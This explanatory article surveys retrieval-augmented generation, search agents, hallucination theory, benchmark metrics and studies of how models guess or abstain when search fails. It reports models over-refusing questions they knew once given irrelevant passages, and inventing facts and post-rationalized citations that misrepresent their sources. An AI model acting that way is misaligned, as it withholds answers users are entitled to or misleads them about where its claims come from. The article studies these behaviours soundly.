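# Retrieval, failed searches and guessing in language models

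## What are retrieval, hallucination and abstention?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In pretraining, a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the words of an enormous body of text well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which is called post-training. During training, the weights come to store many facts, and the model can use them to answer many questions without being given any documents. Researchers call this closed-book answering.

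This stock of facts has gaps, and it lacks anything that happened after developers collected the training text. Models often answer questions about the missing facts anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Such an answer is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The instruction allowed for abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or reporting that a search found nothing.

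A common remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents that may be relevant to the question so that the model depends less on its weights. If the search doesn't find the right document, the model must still either guess or abstain, but now it also has unhelpful text in its context.

### How one retrieval query works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the basic method its name, usually shortened to RAG. The system fetches documents for a question and gives both to the model, which then answers.

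A retrieval system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each chunk, a small neural network computed an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Questions get embeddings too, and a question lies close to the chunks likely to answer it. The chunks and their embeddings form the index.

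*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives the example question of who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The retriever, the component that searches the index, scores the chunks against the question. It can compare embeddings, as in the 2020 system, or count shared words and give rare words more weight, as Khan and Bhuyan's retriever did. It keeps the few chunks with the best scores, five in their case. (Many systems add a reranking step here, in which a second model improves the order of the candidates.) For the Joker question, the five included a passage from the article on Heath Ledger, which names the role and the film, and the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentions the Joker several times but does not answer the question.

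Next the system assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt contained the numbered passages, the question, and instructions to use only those passages, end every sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were not enough to answer the question. The model then wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the first passage.

In the 2020 version the arithmetic behind the answer is explicit. Write x for the question, y for a possible answer and z for a retrieved passage. Then

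p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top passages.

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the model produces the answer after reading that passage. Khan and Bhuyan's set-up drops the sum and puts all five passages into one prompt, so the model has to weigh them itself.

The retriever returns its five top-ranked passages even if none of them is good. The ranking is relative, so if the index holds nothing on the subject, the five least bad passages go into the prompt. A failed search therefore usually returns text, often on a related topic, that lacks sufficient context, meaning enough information to support a definite answer.

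### How a search agent repeats the loop

Basic RAG searches once, usually with the user's own wording, so it is a poor fit for questions where a second search depends on what the first one found. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides when to stop and answer. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the process as a loop. The agent starts with a working memory that holds only the question. At each step, it uses that memory to decide whether to search, reason, call another tool or stop. The system adds the result of each action to the memory. The loop ends when the agent chooses to stop or reaches a fixed limit on steps, and the model then writes its answer from the contents of the memory.

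Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built a simple search agent that answers questions requiring two facts from two different paragraphs. It can search for a paragraph, look up a keyword, or finish with an answer, and it gets eight actions in all. The experimenters could break the search tool by replacing each result with a paragraph from another question. In one run with a broken tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled every result irrelevant. By the sixth step, its reasoning contained a relevant fact from training, that a person named Barlow is in a band, but it kept searching until it had used all eight actions and never answered.

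Even a well-designed agent has difficulty deciding when to stop searching. One useless result is weak evidence that the information can't be found, since a reworded query may work. An agent that stops at once misses everything a second query would have found, while one that never stops uses up its whole budget on sources that have nothing. Agents also answer too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that search agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) answered before they had gathered sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs.

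### Two sources for every answer

A model with retrieved text in its prompt can still use what is stored in its weights. Lewis and colleagues called the weights parametric memory and the document index non-parametric memory, and their system drew on both. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may have come from passages that held clues but not the answer, but the weights clearly contributed. When Lewis and colleagues gave the underlying model the words "The Sun" with no documents, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

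When retrieval fails, answering from the weights can be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless search results in a row on 284 questions. The system then forced it to answer, and it was right on 114 of them. Most of those correct answers presumably came from training, because the search tool had given it so little. But nothing in the output marks which source a sentence came from, so a recalled fact, a guess and a faithful summary of a retrieved passage can all read the same.

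Citations help less than one might expect, because a model may produce an answer without using the documents and then find one to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, calls this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan tested for it by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited and asking the question again. In the Joker case, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the television episode, although the Heath Ledger passage was still there. For an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model, the citation moved for 14% of the claims on Natural Questions, 15% and 9% on two other sets that draw on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set of web pages. This is evidence that the model places some citations by matching words, but it does not show where those answers came from. Larger models may do better.

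Because a model can draw on both its training and the text it is given, "hallucination" has a second meaning in the research. Some benchmarks apply the word to any statement that the supplied text does not support, even an accurate detail recalled from training. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which automatic labels wrongly marked 52.9% of factually correct answers as hallucinations. The figure fell to 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra detail from the answers. The stricter meaning may well be right for a contract summary, but a test of whether search stops models from stating falsehoods should judge answers by whether they are true.

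### Why models invent rare facts

Pretraining partly explains why a gap in a model's weights leads to an invented date instead of silence. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has read enough text rarely gets them wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets as a comparison. A program can learn to sort the photographs into cats and dogs, but no amount of training will let it determine a pet's birthday from one, because the picture contains no information about the date. Many facts about people can't be inferred from patterns either. If a birthday appears only in one obituary, a model cannot work it out from anything else it has read.

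Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this into a rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts seen once are counted to estimate how often unseen facts will come up, because nobody can count the unseen facts directly. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the draws in a large sample are things that turned up only once, about a fifth of the next draws should be new. If the model never saw a person's birthday, it has 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer any of them.

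In full, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts seen once, E the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N the number of training examples and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that of the answers to which it gives a 75% chance, 75% are right. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the second and third terms take off only about half a percentage point each. The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent of one another, that each question has one correct answer, that the training data contain no errors, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training data; the bound is informative only if the model is close to calibrated.

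Real data violate several of these assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the training text to lead to more errors. The rule also gives only a lower bound on errors. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor storage in the weights could be the cause.

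The rule applies only to pretraining. A model that always abstained would make no errors but would be terribly calibrated, and post-training can make a model abstain somewhat more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so further largely because tests give abstention no credit. The rule also implies that the rare facts a model most needs to look up are the ones on which its weights are least reliable if the search fails.

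### Correct, wrong, abstained

Most of the evidence on guessing comes from short questions with one right answer, where each response is classed as correct, wrong or an abstention. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual definitions and presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 such questions. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. An answer that gives both names is also wrong, even if it says only that van Dijk probably scored. "I don't know" counts as an abstention, as does advice to look up the answer online.

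Take 100 questions, of which a model gets 60 correct and 25 wrong and abstains on 15. Several measures follow from those three numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers out of all questions | 60/100 | 60% |
| Error rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 25/100 | 25% |
| Precision: correct answers out of questions attempted | 60/85 | 71% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 25/85 | 29% |
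| Wrong answers out of all non-correct responses | 25/40 | 62.5% |
| Net score: correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 60 − 25 | 35 |

Researchers have used the term "hallucination rate" for three of these figures: 25%, 29% and 62.5%. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator for one of its rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. This rate is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer.

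The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Those errors make up about 57% of its non-correct responses, which is its "hallucination rate". Claude 4.5 Haiku, on the 2025 version of the test, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it got about 22% of all questions wrong. The comparison is loose because the two versions use different question sets, but anyone who read only the published rates would think the older model made fewer false statements.

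Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The other model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Their precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, works out at about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

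Because a longer answer can contain many claims, researchers must also choose whether to measure errors per claim or per response. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for models with web access, 12.7% of the claims by the model o3 were incorrect, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

These measures don't show whether an abstention was justified. Some of the 15 abstentions in the example may be over-refusals, cases where the model would have answered correctly. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) counts over-refusals separately from abstentions on questions the model could not answer. This requires finding out what the model would have answered. Without the separate count, a model can raise its precision by attempting only the easiest questions.

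## How far does retrieval reduce factual errors?

Search removes most errors on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites two results on the SimpleQA test. GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web, got 90% right, and gpt-5-thinking with web search got 95.1%. The test's makers estimate that about 3% of its questions contain errors, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, without web access, got 22%.

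SimpleQA is close to a best case for search. Each question has one short answer that doesn't change over time, and a single web page will often contain it. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set consists of questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer correctly. How much search helps therefore depends heavily on the questions.

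The reduction in errors also depends on the search system. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia once per question. WebGPT, which Mishra and colleagues count among the forerunners of today's search agents, could run its own queries and browse web pages through a text interface before answering. Current chatbots can search the live web many times, so the error rates of those early systems are mostly of historical interest.

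A fair test of retrieval keeps the model, questions and grading the same and changes only whether the model can search. Many rankings compare different models instead, including Google's FACTS benchmark, which uses web search through the Brave search engine. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools helped, but also that Google's own model ranked first. Google keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for any developer to train for them. HalluHard is more useful here because Fan and colleagues tested two strong models with and without search.

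### Harder questions, in conversation

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Two hundred of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-free?* (2025), a study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The other 50 imitate past Californian bar exams. In one question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the night before, the mechanic had talked about leaving to visit a distant city. The model must decide whether the court can admit the testimony. Half of the research questions draw on papers with between 5 and 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000.

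The papers and medical guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so that the models' training data could include them. This leaves out recent events, where search should help most.

Each conversation has three turns. After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

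For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues score individual claims. An automatic checker splits each answer into claims, and the researchers sample five of them. For each claim, the checker runs up to five rounds of searches, opens web pages and PDFs in full, and selects the most relevant text, about 1,500 words. It then uses GPT-5-mini to assess whether the cited source is right and whether it supports the claim. A claim must pass both tests. One failed claim described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. That paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that stay the same over time. SAFE, an older checking method, uses only search-result snippets, so it can miss such errors when the relevant sentence is deep in a document.

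GPT-5-mini, with web search, checks each programming answer for software packages, functions or options that don't exist, such as a made-up option to ignore comments in a standard Python function. A single invention fails the whole answer.

HalluHard counts a true claim as a failure if its citation doesn't support it, so its failure rates don't measure how often models make false statements. This is the stricter of the two meanings of "hallucination" in the research. The rule is especially hard on a model without search, which has to produce both the fact and its source without looking them up. Some of the improvement with search must therefore come from better citations.

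The checker also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared it with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten answers. It matched the humans' joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgements about content. The two humans agreed on 92.5% of the content judgements, so some claims were hard to judge.

### Scores with and without search

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and all 200 in programming. The table gives the share of answers that failed in programming and the share of claims that failed in the other three fields.

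| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate of Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2-thinking by 29%. Both reductions were larger than the difference between the very small GPT-5-nano and the full-size GPT-5, which averaged 85.1% and 71.8% without search. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest failure rate of any model without search, but Opus 4.5 did better once both could search, so a ranking of models without search is a poor guide to which will make fewer errors with search.

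Fan and colleagues tested only two models, which is a narrow basis for a general estimate. They left out Gemini with search because their checker could not open the links it returned, and open-weight models because those models' interfaces had no built-in search. Both tested models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The gains came mostly from research and medicine, where the questions call for details of particular documents. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because a paper's title appears all over the web, while its detailed findings may appear only in its full text. This fits the rule about facts seen only once in training. A model can learn that a paper exists without learning much about its contents, and search can supply those details if it reaches the full text. Search helps less with the mechanic's case, because the rules of evidence are in many textbooks and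 the difficulty is applying them to the facts.

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions. Some asked about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up items and more likely to invent details about the real ones. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. Such items are good candidates for search if their details are online.

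### Two cases in which search did not help

In two of the eight comparisons, the failure rate was higher with search. It rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law, and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming.

Chance could explain both increases. Each legal figure is based on at most 1,500 claims, so if the claims were independent, the difference between two such figures would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.7 percentage points. For programming, with 600 answers per figure, it would be about 2.6 points. Each increase is only about 1.2 or 1.3 times its standard error. The real uncertainty may well be greater, because claims from the same conversation tend to fail together.

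On the legal questions, the amount of reasoning before answering had a larger effect than search. Without search, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The gap between medium and high effort is almost eight points, nearly four times the apparent harm from search, and low effort did better than medium. Scores with and without search can therefore be compared fairly only if both used the same effort setting.

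Companies don't always make their evaluation results easy to check. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that in the model's system card, the technical document released with it, OpenAI did not always properly explain how it had run its evaluations.

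Search may still make answers worse in some cases. Mishra and colleagues warn that this can happen when a system fetches documents for every question, whether or not the question needs them. In programming, an out-of-date help page could lead a model to use a function that no longer exists. But search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate in programming, so if the increase in Opus 4.5's failure rate is real, the cause is probably how that model searched or used the results.

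Errors can also persist from one turn to the next. In law, research and medicine, failure rates tended to rise as conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the context alongside any new search results. In programming, failure rates tended to fall because follow-up questions usually narrowed to a single function or bug.

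### The right source with the wrong detail

A wrong answer after a search can mean that the search missed the information, or that the model had it and failed to use it. These failures need different remedies, but an overall error rate counts them together. HalluHard partly separates them for research questions, because it scores the reference and the content of each claim separately.

With search, the share of claims with bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported content remained more common. It fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

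With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's research claims failed, but only 6.4% had a bad reference, so at least 46% of its claims cited an acceptable source that did not support them. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 23% for Opus 4.5. A user who checked only that each cited paper existed would have missed all of these errors.

In many of these cases, the model had probably never seen the relevant passage, rather than misread it. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs directly from their search results. A model could find the right paper, see a title and perhaps a summary, and then invent the rest. HalluHard's checker, which could open PDFs, would catch the invented detail.

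The choice of sources probably matters too. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited far more encyclopedic pages, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in unsupported content. If they are right, GPT-5.2-thinking did worse partly because it retrieved more scholarly sources that it could not access in full. Better access to documents might then prevent many of these errors without changing the model.

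Models make some errors even when the answer is in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues describe an effect called "lost in the middle", in which models often ignore relevant text in the middle of a long input. This limits the gain from fetching more pages, because each extra page raises the chance that the prompt contains the answer but also adds text in which the model can overlook it.

### Errors in everyday use

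OpenAI's chart of errors in ChatGPT traffic reflects ordinary use better than benchmarks do, because benchmark questions are not a random sample of what people ask. All four models in the chart had browsing enabled, so it can't show how browsing affected their error rates. Even with search, the models differed widely. The share of incorrect claims was 12.9% for GPT-4o, about the same for o3, 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking.

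The best model, gpt-5-thinking, made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, averaging 7.2 against 7.7, so its lower error rate does not come from saying much less. Combined with the error rates, these averages imply roughly one incorrect claim in every three gpt-5-thinking responses and slightly more than one in every o3 response. Some of the difference may come from how often each model searched, since browsing was available but not necessarily used.

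For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic matters.

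Full Fact found that many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also credited sources inconsistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

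Retrieval does not automatically prevent errors like these. An outdated figure may come from a model's weights or from an old web page that a search has found. Such a page can look like sufficient context because it gives a definite answer to the question, and only its date reveals the problem. A correct page about voting in England can also lead to a wrong answer for somebody in Northern Ireland. To avoid that, the chatbot has to detect that the question doesn't specify a place, then either ask for it or give the rules for each nation.

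Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. Repeating them daily is still useful because it can reveal when a chatbot's answers change even though the facts have not. With only one test per question, a benchmark would score that chatbot as right or wrong depending on the day.

### Errors that search cannot fix

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example of an error that search should fix. Asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model each invented a different one. They dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007, and two of them also named the wrong university. The dissertation is from 2001. None of the models searched the web, where a library record would probably have given the correct details.

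The same paper reports a test in which models were asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. These trials took place in 2025, and newer models may well count correctly. The question already contains all the information needed to answer it, so a search engine would not help with this kind of error, but a few lines of code to count the letters would.

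Even when a search finds every figure a calculation needs, a model can still reason badly and combine them wrongly. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning mistakes from their definition of hallucination because these mistakes reflect a different ability. They also treat failure to retrieve the right documents as a separate problem.

Even a perfect search engine can't supply a fact that nobody has written down, or one recorded only in places search engines can't reach. Kalai's birthday may be such a fact.

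## What do models do when search returns nothing useful?

The best response to a failed search depends on how it failed. The simplest failure is an error message or an empty result. News publishers, for example, can tell web crawlers to stay off their sites, so a chatbot may get nothing back when it looks for an article that any reader can open. A search may also return pages on the wrong subject, as in the broken-tool experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, where every result was a paragraph from another question.

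Other failures are harder to notice because the pages look relevant. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" code its name. A page that explains the error and lists its usual causes is on the right topic but never mentions a laboratory. The retrieved material may also cover only part of a question. In an example from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score they need and whether their grade average is high enough. The material covers only the first two points.

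Sometimes the results contain an answer, but it is out of date or other pages contradict it. Pham and colleagues ask for the most recent award that the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together. Most search results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the three later won the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Some questions have no answer. Pham and colleagues also ask for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. Search results point to 1729, which is the smallest number with that property but is not a cube. No cube is the sum of two positive cubes, so no such cube exists.

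"I don't know" is a good answer to the laboratory question, unless the model knows the answer from training. The model should give the student two answers and say that the material doesn't cover the grade average. It should search again for the award question and respond to the cube question with a correction. A test that counts only abstentions will miss some good responses to a failed search.

### What counts as enough information

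*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes successful searches from failed ones. It defines a text as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" here means that it could be an answer to the question, so if the question asks where somebody was born, the answer must be a place.

The definition does not refer to the correct answer because Joren and colleagues wanted a check that a system could run on a live question, without an answer key. A sufficient text can therefore be wrong. A passage that names CERN is sufficient for the laboratory question, although Robert Cailliau, who helped to develop the web there, has dismissed the story of room 404 as a myth. A page that gives only the 2018 Turing Award could also pass.

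The text must also supply every link in a chain of reasoning. If the question is where Bob was born, a text stating only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A text is also insufficient if it leaves an ambiguity unresolved. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the country clear. Texts that contradict themselves or contain only part of the necessary information are insufficient too.

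Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater to apply the definition to many questions. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the text, a short statement of the criterion and one worked example. The model had to list the smaller questions it needed to settle, answer them, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. On 115 cases that people had labelled by hand, the rater was right 93.0% of the time. Without the worked example it was right for 87.0% of cases, and a simple check for whether the known correct answer appeared in the text was right for 80.9%. The cases were deliberately hard, since many of the insufficient texts contained a name from the question. With only 115 cases, the rater's true accuracy could easily be four or five percentage points higher or lower.

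### Fewer abstentions with documents

Joren and colleagues then tested several models on three sets of questions. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that may change, and supplied web pages FreshQA's creators had chosen to support the answers. They also used 500 questions each from MuSiQue, which requires the model to combine two to four facts, and HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The rater classified the documents as sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only about 44% of those in each of the other two sets.

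Models abstained less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the context may raise a model's confidence.

These figures are weaker evidence of guessing than they look, because they cover all the questions, including those the documents answered. A model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where more than three quarters of the questions had sufficient context, so most of its fall in abstentions was probably desirable.

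The prompt may also have inflated the abstention rates without documents. When the models had search results, the prompt told them to answer using only those results. Joren and colleagues print no separate prompt for the large models without documents. If they used the same prompt and left the results empty, a model that abstained was following instructions. They print a prompt for testing the small model Mistral without documents, which tells it to use its own knowledge and say "I don't know" if uncertain. If the large models received that prompt, they were explicitly allowed to abstain, which the prompt with search results did not do. Joren and colleagues think that Gemini's 100% abstention rate may reflect how often the answers in FreshQA change. But FreshQA also includes questions with permanent answers, and a model as strong as Gemini 1.5 Pro should have been able to answer some of those.

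The published numbers are not fully consistent either. With documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 73.1% of the FreshQA questions with sufficient context and 33.3% of the rest, or about 64% overall. Errors and abstentions together make up the other 36%, so the 52% abstention rate must come from other questions or runs. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, though its direction may well be right.

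### Right answers from insufficient text

The questions with insufficient context are a better test because the search has, by definition, failed. The large models still often answered them correctly. Joren and colleagues report a range of 35–62%, but their detailed results run from 33.3% to 61.4%.

| Correct answers with insufficient context | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
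| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these successes. But some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents, so they read examples to find other causes. Some questions are easy to guess, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. In other cases the model combined a fact from the text with one it had learned in training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model could answer if it had learned the roles in training. The rater also made mistakes, so some of the texts rated "insufficient" were presumably sufficient.

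A model that always abstained when the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context and GPT-4o got 61.4% of those right, so this rule would have removed correct answers to about a third of all the questions. Joren and colleagues instead decide when the model should answer by combining the rater's label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's own confidence.

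How often the models guessed wrongly depends on the questions. Joren and colleagues write that models given insufficient context tend to hallucinate more than they abstain. Yet in the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, all five models they tested abstained at least half the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash abstained on 73.1% and was wrong on 19.2%. GPT-4o was wrong on 15.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40.4%. Fifty-two cases are too few to rank the models precisely, since each case is worth almost two percentage points, but they do show that these models could abstain, though not reliably, when a text lacked the answer.

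Rashtchian and Juan, two researchers on the same project, report a larger increase in wrong answers for Gemma, a smaller model. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. But the 10.2% covers all the questions, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the documents were insufficient. Those questions are probably harder, so bad documents may not account for the whole increase.

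### More refusals with irrelevant documents

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), Zhou, Huang and colleagues found the opposite effect. They tested open models of about seven billion parameters on simple questions that each needed only one fact. They first sampled 16 answers to each question without documents, to find out which ones the model already knew. Then they added ten passages to the prompt. The irrelevant passages were hard to dismiss because the researchers had used a search system to pick ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

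The table shows what happened to Qwen-2.5-7B on questions in Chinese, with the shares worked out from the published precision and refusal rates.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 57.3% | 2.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 10.7% | 53.0% | 36.3% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0% |

With ten irrelevant passages, the model refused far more often, but its error rate hardly fell. The main change was that its correct answers fell by almost three quarters. Of the questions it knew, it now refused 35.5% and answered 50.0% wrongly. Zhou and colleagues focus on the refusals, which are clear cases of over-refusal, but the wrong answers were more common.

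The refusals would also have given a user almost no indication of whether the model could have answered without the passages. The model knew the answers to about half of the test questions, and it refused roughly 36% of those and 37% of the rest.

When one of the ten passages was relevant, the model never refused to answer and gave more than twice as many correct answers. It could evidently pick out a useful passage from similar ones, but it was much worse at recognizing when none was useful and falling back on what it already knew.

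Agreement among repeated answers also became a less informative sign of correctness. By this measure, a model that gives the same answer in 15 of 16 samples is highly confident. With only irrelevant passages, the models became strongly overconfident, meaning that their answers agreed with one another more often than they were correct.

Zhou and colleagues also tried training the models to refuse. One method taught Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed to answer correctly without documents. When all ten passages were irrelevant, its over-refusal rate rose from 35.5% to 67.8%. Another method put irrelevant passages into the training prompts and taught the model to answer anyway if it knew the answer. That lowered the rate to 27.0%.

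### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how often the models refused without documents. Qwen refused 2.7% of the questions, so its refusal rate could fall only slightly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question, so its rate could not rise. Two models could therefore refuse equally often when given a useless document, even though one model's refusal rate had risen and the other's had fallen.

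The documents also differed. Joren and colleagues' abstention rates combine good and bad search results, while Zhou and colleagues isolated the case in which every passage is irrelevant. An insufficient text for a MuSiQue question may also contain two of the three facts the model needs, whereas a passage that fails to answer a one-fact question usually offers less help. The closest comparison is with the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, where the models Joren and colleagues tested abstained on 50–73%, compared with Qwen's 36%. The large models were therefore not especially reluctant to abstain when the text was insufficient.

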